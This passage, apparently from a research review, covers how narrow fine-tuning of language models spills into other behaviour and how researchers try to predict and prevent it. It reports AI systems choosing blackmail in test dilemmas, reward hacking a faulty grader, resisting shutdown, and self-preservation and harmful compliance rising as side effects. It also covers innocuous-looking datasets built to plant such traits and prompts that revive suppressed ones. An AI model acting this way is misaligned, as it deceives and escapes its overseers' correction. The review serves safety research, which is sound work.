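Researchers began with about 10,000 dilemmas much like those in the tests and kept only transcripts in which the assistant behaved well. Training on these transcripts helped surprisingly little. The researchers then generated new answers under a system prompt that encouraged Claude to think about its role, be open and leave final decisions to humans. They removed the prompt before training. The assistant still behaved well in every example, but it discussed its values more often.

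In another dataset, the user rather than the assistant faced the dilemma. Users asked for advice on difficult problems, such as how to settle a copyright dispute over AI-generated content, and Claude gave a considered answer.

| Additional training data | Amount | Misbehaviour in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Good behaviour in similar dilemmas | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with more discussion of values | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
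| The same, with more data | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users in dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

The advice data did as well as a dataset of similar dilemmas that was about 28 times as large. The most important step in making it was the last, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the relevant part of its constitution. Without this step, the model still misbehaved in 19% of cases.

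The persona view plausibly explains this. An assistant that doesn't blackmail anyone might be honest, but it might also be timid or not have noticed the opportunity, so the good behaviour alone is weak evidence about its character. A clear explanation of why blackmail is wrong is stronger evidence and applies to many other situations. But the experiment doesn't fully isolate the effect of giving reasons, because the extra instructions and the rewriting could have improved the answers in other ways. The amount of data probably isn't the explanation, since the researchers got similar results when they repeated some of the comparisons with 8,000 transcripts in each dataset.

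Another drawback of training on dilemmas like those in the tests was that it barely improved behaviour in a separate, broader audit. The advice data gave the best overall result in that audit. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on data similar to the test dilemmas, and the model hardly ever chose blackmail in the test, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

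The advice data also weakens the doubt that training on questions and answers can affect behaviour outside chat. It consists entirely of chats without tools, yet it changed what Claude did when it had tools and a goal of its own. In the email experiment, by contrast, a persona learned in chat mostly faded. Judgement may carry over more easily than a manner of speaking, or Claude may generalise better than models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. A reader of *Character trained models can struggle to generalise* proposed trying Anthropic's methods on the email test, which would help to decide between these explanations. The author doubted that the methods would work well on such small models.

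Kutasov and colleagues also tried changing what a model expects of AI systems before it learns to be an assistant. They suspected that Claude had taken the dilemmas for the opening of a dramatic story and behaved like an AI from science fiction. Claude misbehaved more when the test gave the AI a different name, which is some evidence for this explanation. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* starts from a similar concern, that texts about malicious AI may lead models to act the same way.

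The researchers therefore trained a base model on machine-written documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. A large, carefully made set reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't written to target blackmail. Stories can also explain a character's reasons. The researchers added about 12,000 such stories, in which characters set boundaries, handled self-criticism or stayed calm in difficult conversations, and misbehaviour fell by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. The benefits of training on documents persisted through later RL. The researchers don't know whether the psychological themes mattered or whether any stories about kind, ethical AIs would have worked as well.

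None of this shows that a small hand-written set could do the same. Claude wrote the data, and even the 3 million tokens of advice are about 200 times as long as the 200 cookery answers. These were also the most successful of many datasets Anthropic tried. Kutasov and colleagues warn that other developers' models may respond differently to the same methods, and have no systematic evidence of how well the methods will work as models become more capable. So the advice experiment is better evidence of what good data can achieve than of what developers should usually expect.

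The cook could still use the idea by adding a brief reason for the format to some answers, such as that a short list is easier to follow at the stove. This might lead the model to give longer answers about tax, where a short list doesn't suit the question, but that's a guess because the experiments were about ethics, not layout.

### A conversational tone from 100 examples

A small set of questions and answers can work very well if the aim is only to change the tone. Marquardt and Brule (2025), in *Fine-tuning on simulated data outperforms prompting for agent tone of voice*, wanted assistants whose answers sounded natural when read aloud. They had Gemini 2.0 Flash write questions and answers from Wikipedia passages on many subjects, then rephrase the answers in a plainer, chattier way.

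After training on 100 of these examples, GPT-4o mini gave conversational answers to 90.8% of new questions and GPT-4.1 mini to 90.1%. With a detailed system prompt and no fine-tuning, the rates were 29.4% and 45.6%.

After training on 100 examples, a Llama model with 1 billion parameters gave conversational answers between 23% and 95% of the time, depending on the learning rate, the size of the trainable add-on and the numerical precision. It passed 90% in only 3 of 18 configurations after 100 examples, and in 11 of 18 after 1,000. Someone who tries 100 examples once and sees little change may gain more from changing the training settings than from adding examples.

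The result is also narrower than it sounds. Marquardt and Brule counted an answer as conversational if it scored at least 60 for Flesch reading ease. That formula is based on the lengths of words and sentences, so it can't distinguish a kind answer from a curt one. The test questions came from the same process as the training questions, and the system prompt specified a conversational tone in both cases, so the experiment provides little evidence about other settings. After fine-tuning, the answers were at least as similar in meaning to the reference answers as before, but that measure could easily miss a wrong date. Restack, which sponsored the research, sells software for deploying such models.

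Even so, a few hundred good examples should be enough to give single replies a simple tone or layout, if the model already knows the subject matter and the developer chooses suitable settings. They are most useful when that tone suits every question the assistant will get. To teach a warm tone for all subjects, 200 answers on many subjects would be a better choice than 200 on cookery, because warmth would be the main thing the varied answers had in common.

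The supermarket would need more than hand-written questions and answers. To keep the assistant's character in its emails, the developers should include examples in which it uses the stock search and writes to customers. Opening hours and prices belong in a document it can look up. If a customer keeps pressing it to approve an unsafe way of preserving meat, its response will depend less on the cook's tone than on whether training has given it a sound understanding of why safety matters.

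## Whether side effects can be predicted before training

Side effects are easy to explain once they have appeared. Bostock's readers, for example, explained the lavatory answers equally well from opposite premises. Predicting a side effect in advance is a harder test of an explanation, and it would also let developers reject a dataset before training on it.

Each explanation of spillover implies a different way to predict it. If fine-tuning only selects a style, a developer can look at the tone and layout of the training answers and expect little else to change. If models learn accidental patterns, the developer can check which new prompts resemble the training prompts. On the persona view, the developer can predict what else the writer of the answers would do, with little effort, by having the original model play that person. On the shared-default view, the developer can mainly predict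 where a change will appear, based on how close the training context is to the default, but not what the change will be.

### Raising one trait and measuring the others

In October 2026, Hunter and colleagues compared many such forecasts. They chose 24 traits, including cooperation, narcissism, power-seeking and claiming to be sentient, and tried to raise each one in four ways:

- a system prompt that asks for the trait
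- eight examples of the trait placed in the prompt
- SFT on 50 demonstrations
- RL, with a judge model's score for the trait as the reward

Hunter and colleagues used Qwen3.5-9B, its base version and the much larger Nemotron-3-Super-120B, but did not use every method on every model. The judge scored each resulting model from 0 to 100 on all 24 traits. Spillover onto a trait is its score after training minus its score before. They first stretched the scale near 0 and 100, where small differences would otherwise disappear, and then divided by how much scores for that trait usually vary, so a change of 1 means roughly the same for every trait.

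The other traits typically moved about a quarter as far as the target trait (the median ratio was 0.27). They moved further when the target trait did. The researchers left out 24 of the 240 runs because the target trait barely moved. For example, SFT did not make either finished assistant more agreeable or more caring towards users, although it worked on the base model. The assistants were probably near the top of the scale already, which suggests that 200 warm cookery answers may not make a modern assistant much warmer.

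The table shows how well various forecasts matched the spillover from SFT. A rank correlation of 1 means the forecast put all the changes in the right order, and 0 means its order was no better than random.

| Basis of the forecast | Rank correlation | Needs a trial training run? |
|---|---|---|
| The same SFT on the other models | 0.71 | Yes |
| A system prompt asking for the trait | 0.58 | No |
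| The average effect of SFT on other traits (drift) | 0.58 | Yes |
| RL for the same trait | 0.42 | Yes |
| Claude Opus 5.5's judgement | about 0.35 | No |
| SFT on neutral data | 0.34 | Yes |
| Correlations between traits in people | 0.32 | No |
| The model's own judgement | 0.24 | No |
| The reverse experiment (training on B to forecast A's effect on B) | 0.18 | Yes |

The system prompt predicted side effects well for a method that takes very little compute. This supports the persona view, since asking a model to be narcissistic and training it on narcissistic answers have broadly similar side effects. But if both methods just selected the same character, their side effects should agree more closely than 0.58, and those of SFT and RL should agree more closely than 0.42. Hunter and colleagues conclude that the persona selection model is "directionally correct" but "far from exhaustive",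 partly because it doesn't explain why the training method matters.

The drift is harder to explain by the content of the data. The researchers forecast the effect of training on cooperation by averaging the effects of training on all the other traits. This forecast used no information about cooperation, yet it was as accurate as the one based on the system prompt. Whatever trait it was learning, Qwen3.5-9B tended to claim sentience more, refuse fewer harmful requests and show less care for the user. Across the 24 traits, its drift had a correlation of 0.88 with the difference between the assistant and its base version. Fine-tuning of almost any kind seems to undo some of the assistant's earlier training.

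Some of the drift may instead come from the model that wrote the training answers, which was mostly Claude Sonnet 4.6. In an earlier experiment, Hunter and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on answers that three other models had written without being asked to show any trait. Llama's traits moved towards those of the model that wrote the answers. The correlation was strongest with Qwen3-8B (0.90), weaker with GPT-4.1 mini (0.71), and weakest with Nemotron (0.38), where it could have been due to chance.

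None of the theories the researchers gave Claude clearly improved its predictions. In some trials, they told it to assume that training teaches surface style, that training shifts the assistant's persona, or that spillover follows human psychology. The correlations ranged from 0.21 to 0.35. The theories may not have clearly helped because they are all incomplete, or because it isn't obvious how to turn any of them into a numerical prediction.

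### Harmless traits that raised harmful ones

Several traits that a developer might want had unwelcome side effects in all three models. The numbers below are averages over the models, in standard deviations.

| Trait taught by SFT | Harmful trait that rose | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Claiming sentience | Self-preservation | +1.10 |
| Cooperation | Compliance with harmful requests | +0.84 |
| Willingness to take risks | Compliance with harmful requests | +0.65 |
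| Cooperation | Punitiveness | +0.62 |
| Rule-based ethics | Self-preservation | +0.57 |
| Virtue ethics | Spitefulness | +0.56 |

Human psychology would suggest that an assistant trained to be cooperative also becomes more agreeable and caring, but both traits fell by 0.52. In hindsight, this may be because a cooperative assistant goes along with whatever people ask, including requests to harm somebody, though that doesn't explain why it would become more punitive. Drift probably accounts for some of the extra compliance, since training on other traits raised compliance by an average of 0.56 in Qwen3.5-9B.

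If the effect also works in reverse, a developer could train a model to comply with harmful requests, see which harmless traits rise, and be careful about teaching those. This worked fairly well for RL, with a correlation of 0.56, but hardly at all for SFT.

Hunter and colleagues trained each model only once per trait and method, so the exact sizes of the side effects are uncertain. They also point out that a natural answer never shows one trait alone. If a demonstration of cooperation also contains hints of other traits, the model is partly learning those traits directly from the data rather than generalising from cooperation.

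### Datasets that look ordinary

Ye and colleagues, most of them at the research lab Transluce, tested whether a careful reader could notice such hints, using their collection of 6,575 small datasets. Each dataset makes one of eight unwanted or odd behaviours more common. These include resisting shutdown, threatening the user and answering as if it were the 19th century.

An automated search found the datasets. In outline, a program proposed a set of about 150 prompts and answers, fine-tuned a very small model on it and tested that model for the chosen behaviour. Judge models checked that the data looked ordinary and that its effect was hard to guess. The program then altered the most promising candidates and tried again. Three other methods also produced candidates. One of the resulting datasets contains everyday questions unrelated to distress, but a model trained on it responds to criticism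 with repetitive apologies.

Twenty-one machine learning researchers then read some of these datasets and picked which of the eight behaviours each would cause. They were right 63% of the time, and GPT-5.6 Sol was right 86% of the time. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time, because many datasets caused several of the behaviours and Ye and colleagues accepted any of them as correct.

If only the behaviour that the search aimed for counts, the researchers scored 21% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 57%, compared with 12.5% for guessing. Most of the model's other correct answers were "resisting shutdown", which 67% of the datasets in the study caused. Its 86% score therefore overstates how well it could tell one dataset from another, but it was still much better at this than the researchers. Larger models were not reliably better than smaller ones.

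This seems to conflict with Claude's weak forecasts in the 24-trait study, but the tasks were quite different. Picking one of eight fairly dramatic behaviours is easier than ranking hundreds of mostly small changes.

Most of the effects found in the small model used for the search also appeared in other models. When Ye and colleagues fine-tuned five other models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, 72% of the datasets raised the behaviour in all five. Like the 0.71 in Hunter and colleagues' table, this suggests that a trial run on a small model is worth doing. Such a run is least reliable for effects that are hard to predict, which is where a developer needs it most. Of the datasets whose effect none of the three judge models had predicted, only 53% raised the behaviour in every model, compared with 84% of those whose effect all three had predicted. Some datasets also failed to produce their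 effect again when the researchers repeated the training.

A broad description of the data can mislead even when the data is openly harmful. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) compared models trained on different 5% subsets of the same harmful data. One subset led to misaligned answers up to 60% of the time and another only 20%, although "bad advice" would have accurately described both.

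### From one subject to another

A more modest aim is to predict how far a known behaviour will spread. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on unsafe advice about medicine or extreme sports, and on sycophantic answers to legal or medical questions. They measured how often each model behaved the same way on other subjects, such as cooking or home repairs.

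They found a simple relation after converting each rate to its probit. The probit of a rate is the point on a standard bell curve that has that share of the curve below it, so 50% becomes 0 and 90% becomes about 1.28. Writing this conversion as Φ⁻¹, the relation is

Φ⁻¹(rate outside) ≈ α + β · Φ⁻¹(rate inside)

where "inside" means on the subject of the training data. Each pair of subjects has its own intercept α and slope β.

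Suppose, using invented numbers, that the slope for some pair is 0.8 and the intercept is −1.5. A model that gives unsafe answers to 50% of questions inside the training subject has a probit of 0, so the line gives a probit of −1.5 outside it, or about 7% unsafe answers. At 90% inside, the line gives 0.8 × 1.28 − 1.5 ≈ −0.47, or about 32% outside. At 99% inside, the rate outside is about 64%. The rate outside can therefore differ by a factor of two between models that both seem to have learned the unsafe behaviour almost completely inside the training subject.

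Changes to the learning rate, the length of training and similar settings mostly moved a model along the line instead of off it. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found something similar with other harmful datasets. In most cases, the lower a model's loss on the training data, the more misaligned it was elsewhere, and none of the learning-rate schedules tested was a clear exception.

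In all 14 subject pairs that Mukherjee and colleagues plotted together, the line accounted for at least 90% of the variation. This is partly because they tried learning rates from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻², which produced models that learned nothing, models that learned the behaviour thoroughly, and many in between, and it is easier to fit a line well over such a wide range. A better guide is how well a line fitted to four models predicts the fifth. The median R² on this test was 0.94 for sycophancy and 0.67 for unsafe advice. OLMo-3-7B was one exception, because its unsafe advice spread from sports to medicine with a slope of only 0.16, compared with 0.39 to 0.66 for the other models.

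Sycophancy rates were about as high on new subjects as on the training subject. The model may have learned to flatter users in general, or it may have learned to agree with messages of a particular form. In the printed examples from both training subjects, a user gives a name and then states a mistaken belief. If the test questions from the same source also have this form, a model that had learned only to agree with such messages would agree on every subject.

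The relation can't predict side effects before any training. A developer has to do several trial runs to fit the line for each pair of subjects, then train the new model and measure how often it shows the behaviour in the training subject. The line then saves the developer from testing the model on the other subjects. It predicts only more of the same behaviour, so it couldn't have predicted that training for cooperation would raise punitiveness. The slope also depends on which parts of the model the developer trains. For unsafe advice, it was shallower when only the last three layers were updated than when only the first three were.

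Patterns learned from one model don't always carry over to another. In *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) changed one attribute in a persona prompt at a time, such as the person's tolerance for risk, and measured how much the model's choice between two answers shifted. They then estimated how assistant training had strengthened or weakened each attribute's effect. In 40 of 42 transfers between models, applying one model's pattern to another and adjusting only its overall strength predicted these changes less accurately than assuming that every attribute had changed equally. The study tested prompts rather than narrow fine-tuning, but it gives a reason to check a forecast based on one model before relying on it for another.

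### Forecasts from the model's internal activity

If a model's response to a dataset depends on how it already represents that data, its internal activity before training should contain useful clues. Runjin Chen, Arditi and colleagues proposed one way to use them in *Persona vectors* (2025). Li and colleagues, in their paper on why emergent misalignment is not magical, describe the construction. The model answers under a system prompt that asks for evil and under one that asks for kindness, and the persona vector is the difference in its average activity:

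v = average activity when evil − average activity when kind

A developer can screen a dataset without a trial training run by passing its answers through the original model and measuring how far the model's internal activity points along v, the vector for a given trait. The developer has to suspect the trait in advance, because each trait needs its own vector.

This approach fits well with the persona view that fine-tuning draws on characters the model already has. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) gives that view some support, because it found that persona vectors form early in pretraining and still change a model's behaviour after assistant training. The finding isn't evidence that the vectors predict side effects well.

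Li and colleagues doubt that any one direction can cover all harmful data. They extracted a misalignment direction from each of several fine-tuned models. In OLMo 3.1 32B, the directions from bad medical and bad financial advice were similar, with a cosine of 0.77, but the directions from medical advice and insecure code were unrelated, at −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the medical model raised its misalignment from 4.5% to 15.3%. The result is only indirect evidence against persona vectors, because those are extracted from contrasting prompts and these directions came from models after training. A screen built from a single "evil" direction could still miss some harmful datasets.

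Their own forecast uses a prompt's distance to the centre of the training data, so it doesn't need a trial run either. The distance had a correlation of −0.73 with later harmfulness, but they calculated this on averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, which removes a lot of noise, and reported the result from the best layer. The distance also ranks prompts but doesn't predict how harmful the model will be overall.

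The method failed on changes that left a prompt's meaning the same. When a few random tokens were added to the end of a question, the mildest and worst versions differed in harmfulness score by an average of 51 to 74 points out of 100. Distance was almost useless for predicting these differences. A direction fitted to a fine-tuned model's scores predicted better, with correlations of 0.33 to 0.75 for added tokens and rewordings, but fitting it requires training the model first.

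Two other results are hard to explain with a forecast based only on the speaker's character. When Li and colleagues recast the same content from requests for advice into coding tasks, misalignment fell by about half on average. When they told the original models to be evil, harmfulness showed no consistent relation to distance from the training data. Hunter and colleagues' system prompts forecast fairly well which traits would change, but they may be much worse at forecasting which questions will bring out the change.

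Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, try to imitate the effect of training without doing any. They run the dataset through the original model, average the internal activity at the last token of each example, and add this average h to the model's activity a while it answers a test question:

a′ = a + αh

α sets the strength. The researchers used datasets that instil a preference, such as a fondness for pandas, but seem unrelated to it because people and other models had removed every visible reference to it. The table shows how often Qwen3-14B named each favourite.

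| Favourite | Before training | Forecast | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The forecasts for pandas and the UK are close. The forecast for Reagan gets the direction right but the size very wrong, and the one for New York gets even the direction wrong. Wang and colleagues also tried strengths from 0 to 8 and reported the best result, whereas anyone making a real forecast would have to choose a strength beforehand. Still, keyword searches of the data and GPT-4o's judgments of it had detected nothing. The method took about a fifth of the computing time of fine-tuning, so it could help decide which datasets to test properly.

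Zhang and colleagues tried to predict which questions a harmful dataset would affect most. They used the original model's activity on each question to predict the score of the model's answer after training. The predictions accounted for 20 to 50% of the variation between questions, and worked about as well with activity from the base model. However, to find the formula, they needed scores from a model that had already been trained on harmful data. They also note that the effects can't depend only on the original model, because different datasets affect the same questions differently.

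Preference data gives a developer more information than demonstrations do, because it pairs each preferred answer with a rejected one. Bhalla and colleagues use a sparse autoencoder to find concepts that are significantly more common in either the preferred or the rejected answers, and show the developer the list before training. In an open preference dataset, this method identified signals that favoured excessive styling and sycophancy. Demonstrations contain no rejected answers, so the method doesn't apply directly to the cookery data, although a developer could perhaps compare the cook's answers with the assistant's own.

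### A forecast for the cookery assistant

The easiest check would be to give the original assistant a system prompt asking it to answer as a warm, brief home cook, and then ask it the questions about the bereavement and the flat. This takes minutes and requires no training. The developer could also measure which of the customers' usual questions produce internal activity in the model most similar to that produced by the cookery questions, and read the answers to those most carefully.

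The next step would be to fine-tune one copy of a small open model on the 200 cookery answers, preferably more than once, and a second copy on 200 ordinary answers. Any change that appears in both copies is probably drift, which rewriting the cookery answers would do little to remove. Nobody has shown that these forecasts work as well for style, such as bullet points, as for traits like narcissism, since nearly all the evidence concerns conduct. The forecasts also cover only what the developer thinks to test. Some of the 24 traits worried Hunter and colleagues, and of those, harmless training most often raised self-preservation, which few people would think to test for in a cookery assistant.

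## Whether spillover can be prevented

A remedy for spillover also tests an explanation of why spillover happens. If training on the cookery answers changes a default that every context shares, keeping that default fixed should protect the other contexts. If the model instead infers what sort of person wrote the answers, giving it another reason for their style should stop the inference. But a remedy can work for a different reason than its inventors expected, and some remedies only confine the unwanted behaviour to prompts that nobody has tested.

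### Penalties for changing

The most direct remedy adds a penalty to the loss that grows as the model moves away from its earlier behaviour. The usual measure of this movement is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two sets of next-token probabilities, p and q, it is

D_KL(p ‖ q) = Σ_w p(w) ln( p(w) / q(w) )

The KL divergence, KL(p‖q), is how much more log-probability p gives a token than q does, averaged over tokens drawn from p. It is zero when p and q are identical.

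The divergence depends on the order of p and q. Suppose the original assistant opens 2% of its answers with a stock phrase and the fine-tuned one opens 60% with it. If all other openings count as one alternative, the divergence is 0.81 nats with the original model first and 1.68 nats with the fine-tuned model first.

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues tested such a penalty in *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025). They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on subtly harmful answers about coding, law, medicine and security, one subject at a time. Averaged over the four subjects, the penalty reduced misaligned answers to general questions from 18.8% to 1.6%. It also reduced harmful answers on the training subject from 35.7% to 19.2%, which means it blocked part of what the model was being trained to do, although that behaviour was undesirable in this case.

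This drawback was clearer on a harmless task, in which the researchers taught the model algebra with the meanings of operators such as plus and minus swapped. The model trained with ordinary SFT answered 30 to 38% of questions correctly, while the penalised model never got above 1%. On questions in Faroese, a language the model hardly knew, the penalty did no harm.

But this penalty applies only to the prompts used in fine-tuning. In the cookery example, it would discourage warmth and bullets in answers about custard, where the developer wants them, and would not cover questions about tax or grief.

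### Keeping the default fixed

Zhao and colleagues, who proposed the Persona Hierarchy Model, apply the penalty in a different context from the lesson. For SFT, their persona-preserving regularisation (PPR) minimises

L(θ) = L_task(θ) + E_x[ D_KL( f₀(· | s_ref, x) ‖ f_θ(· | s_ref, x) ) ]

L_task is the ordinary SFT loss under the training prompt, f₀ is the original model, f_θ is the model being trained, and E_x averages over users' questions x. The reference context s_ref is the default, with no added system prompt. The model can therefore change freely under the training prompt but is penalized for changing without it.

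Habits normally spread widely when the training prompt is "You are a helpful assistant". With this prompt, PPR reduced Qwen3-4B's goblin mentions under other prompts from 39.4% to 4.5%, while the rate under the training prompt rose slightly, from 56.0% to 61.0%. Reward hacking under other prompts fell from 69.5% to 10.7%. The penalty applied only to the default context, but the habits also became less common under prompts it had not covered, such as one for a noir detective. This would be expected if the model relies on a shared default across prompts.

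However, the cue explanation predicts the same result. In a variant called replay, the researchers dropped the penalty and mixed in answers that the original model had written without a system prompt. This worked equally well, with goblins in 4.0% of answers under other prompts. Replay trains the model on examples that have both the training prompt and goblins, and on examples that have neither. The model needs this contrast to learn that the prompt is the cue.

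PPR can also turn an arbitrary cue into a reliable trigger for the trained behaviour. When the researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on risky financial advice under a fixed session number, PPR reduced misaligned answers under other prompts from 48.8% to 3.3%, but raised them from 57.1% to 68.8% when the number was present. This helps if the developer wants a harmless style in only one product, but if the data contains something harmful that the developer has overlooked, PPR could hide it.

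For RL, Zhao and colleagues reverse the order of the two models:

L_PPR(θ) = L_RL(θ; s_tr) + w · E_{x, y∼f_θ(·|s_∅, x)}[ D_KL( f_θ(· | s_∅, x, y) ‖ f₀(· | s_∅, x, y) ) ]

Here s_tr is the training prompt, s_∅ is the default context, y is an answer the current model writes in that context, and the weight w is 0.05. This order of the divergence penalises newly discovered tricks more heavily than the reverse order does. If a trick goes from appearing in one answer in a million to one in ten, the divergence is about 1.06 nats in this order and 0.11 in the reverse.

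They trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems with a faulty grader. The model could define its own test function, and it earned full marks if that function ran without an error. The table gives accuracy averaged over four system prompts and the range of reward-hacking rates across them.

| Training | Accuracy | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.5% | 0% |
| Ordinary RL | 44.0% | 41.8–54.7% |
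| RL with a KL penalty under the training prompt | 40.3% | 0% |
| RL with inoculation prompting | 39.1% | 23.3–45.1% |
| RL with PPR | 44.2% | 0–0.2% |

Both penalties stopped the hacking, but only PPR kept the gain in accuracy. That gain was under five points, and the results come from one small model, 150 test problems and three runs per method. Chance could easily explain the small differences in accuracy, but the fall in hacking is far too large for that.

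PPR prevented hacking even under the training prompt, where it had not suppressed the goblins. Zhao and colleagues suggest that RL can reinforce a hack only after the model has tried it, and that the penalty made the model less likely to try. In SFT, the demonstrations contain the behaviour whether or not the model would have tried it.

The 200 cookery answers have no system prompt, so what they teach would conflict with the penalty in the same context. The developer would first have to give the examples their own system prompt, such as one for a cookery page. Somebody who wrote to the general assistant about a bereavement should then get the old style of reply, but PPR would not help somebody who sent the same message to the cookery page.

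### Asking for the unwanted trait

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) and Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested a stranger remedy at about the same time, in separate papers both called *Inoculation Prompting*. In the training examples, the developer includes an instruction to show the unwanted trait, then leaves it out when people use the model.

Suppose the developer likes the cook's warmth but not the bullets, and adds "Always answer in three short bullets" to all 200 examples. The instruction alone might raise the model's probability of starting with a bullet from 0.02 to 0.6. The loss on that choice then falls from 3.9 to 0.5 nats before any training, so making bullets the model's normal style would reduce it only a little further. The instruction doesn't mention warmth, so the model must still learn that from the examples. The bullets are also weak evidence about the writer's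 persona, because the writer was told to use them.

In a very similar experiment, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters, with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish". When they removed the instruction after training, the model almost never answered in Spanish but still often used capitals. The separation wasn't perfect, because the instruction also made the model learn capitals less strongly.

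Tan and colleagues found that a single instruction, "You are a malicious, evil assistant", greatly reduced the broad misalignment that came from insecure code, reward hacking and unpopular tastes. The effect on unpopular tastes suggests that the model had taken them as a sign of ill will, which would help explain Woodruff's results. Instructions that didn't describe the unwanted behaviour didn't have this effect, even when their wording was very similar to one that worked. This fits the persona view, but Tan and colleagues' own explanation, that a less surprising trait puts less pressure on the model to change, doesn't require the model to infer a speaker.

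Wichers and colleagues suggest choosing the instruction that most strongly brings out the behaviour in the original model. In four of their five cases, how strongly an instruction did this correlated with how well it worked in training, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.90. It did not predict how well instructions worked for a base model that ignored them. Small changes of wording also mattered. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced sycophancy much more than the same sentence beginning with "Respond".

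Inoculation also affected style and conduct differently in their sycophancy experiment. When the training prompts asked for praise, the resulting model praised users less, but in most cases it agreed with their mistakes as often as before, or more often. Some instructions that treated the user as correct reduced this false agreement, but no other kind did. A developer who inoculates against a gushing tone may therefore still get a model that agrees with users' mistakes, which is more harmful.

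Inoculation has other limits. In Kaczér and colleagues' tests, it only reduced average misalignment from 18.8% to 11.5% in the 7-billion-parameter model, though it worked better in a 32-billion-parameter one. It worked poorly in Zhao and colleagues' RL experiment, where the instruction described the loophole and probably helped the model find it. Developers also have to know which trait to name. Vennemeyer and colleagues found that inoculated models still drifted towards Dark Triad answers after long training on harmless data.

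### When the trait comes back

The main failure researchers reported in 2026 is that an inoculated trait can return. Dubiński and colleagues repeated the experiment with 90 facts about Hitler, training the models under the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". They asked the models their name, using the answer format of the training data. Without a system prompt, seven of the ten inoculated models said Hitler at most 1% of the time, compared with 31% for models trained without inoculation. When the researchers restored the instruction, the rate was close to 100%.

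Other prompts also made the name Hitler reappear in the models' answers. "When roleplaying, be funny!" had no effect on some models but produced the name up to 90% of the time in others. Even "Never adopt any unexpected characters" triggered it. Models trained on insecure code under the "malicious, evil" instruction gave misaligned answers with the system prompt "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI", though that prompt doesn't seem malicious or much like the training prompt.

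A stylistic habit can return in the same way. Kwon and colleagues inoculated models against capital letters and found that some other system prompts brought the capitals back. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, a prompt that merely mentioned "quarantine mode" increased misalignment even without the special token. So a cookery assistant inoculated against bullet points might start using them again under a system prompt that says to avoid them.

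Training on the model's own answers helps in some cases. Dubiński and colleagues taught GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions under an inoculation prompt. When given that prompt again, the model gave misaligned answers 21.6% of the time if another model had written the training answers, and 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had written them itself. Training Qwen3-32B on its own answers did not reliably help. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) describes a possible repair, a further round of training that teaches the inoculated model to give its normal answers even when the inoculation prompt is present.

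### Mixing in ordinary answers

Murray and colleagues used balancing examples to show a model where one habit should stop. A more general remedy is to mix in ordinary data on many subjects, which doesn't require identifying the habit first.

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) gives a reason to expect this to work. The researchers examined 33 narrowly fine-tuned models, including some that had learned false facts about baking cakes. They ran each model on unrelated web text and compared its internal activity over the first five tokens with that of the same model before fine-tuning. The average difference pointed to the subject of the training. When they added an amplified version of this difference to the internal activity of a model trained on the cake facts and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the model began writing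 about baking cakes.

Narrow training left the models with a constant push towards its subject, even on unrelated text. Removing the push made the models worse at predicting their fine-tuning data and better at predicting unrelated data. The researchers suspect that the models had overfitted to what all the examples had in common. Mixing unrelated text into the training data removed most of the push, but in some cases the model also learned the intended material less well.

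How much ordinary data a developer needs depends on the test. Kaczér and colleagues added ordinary answers equal to 5% of the training data. This reduced average misalignment on general questions from 18.8% to 2.2%, with almost no effect on what the model learned about the training subject. They did better, at 1.0%, by choosing the ordinary answers with the highest score

s = (loss under misaligned models − loss under the aligned model) / (loss under the aligned model + ε)

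where ε is a small constant that prevents very low losses from dominating. A high score means that misaligned models find a good answer much more surprising than an aligned one does. The researchers also left out refusals, which had made the model's answers less coherent. Adding more randomly chosen answers harmed coherence too, unless the original model had written them.

Dubiński and colleagues had less success with mixing. Even when 80% of the training data was ordinary conversations, the model still gave harmful answers to requests for a Python string. Training on 10,000 helpful conversations afterwards worked much better, with misaligned answers to 0.41% of such requests, compared with 22.3% for the mixture. Later examples may have more influence, as OpenAI's repair with 120 examples of secure code also suggests.

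For 200 cookery answers, 5% would be ten ordinary ones, which could hardly cover grief, tax and everything else people ask about. In such a small dataset, which situations the ordinary answers cover probably matters more than their share of the data. Adding them needn't weaken the wanted style, since Zhao and colleagues' replay left goblins at least as common under the training prompt. But if the developer wants the warmth everywhere, the ordinary answers should be warm too, and differ from the cookery answers only in length and layout. Otherwise the model will learn to be warm only about food.

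### Blocking a direction during training

If fine-tuning makes a model draw on an unwanted character, a developer could block the internal direction that represents it. Casademunt and colleagues proposed such a method, concept ablation fine-tuning, in 2025. Nadaf removed a persona subspace from the model's activations during training, which eliminated broad misalignment but also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour. When Nadaf instead removed the subspace from the updates to the model's weights, 26.6% of answers were misaligned, compared with 26.7% without the removal. To prevent broad misalignment, the subspace apparently has to be absent from the activations while the model learns.

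Preventive steering does the opposite and adds the unwanted direction during training:

h̃ = h + α·e

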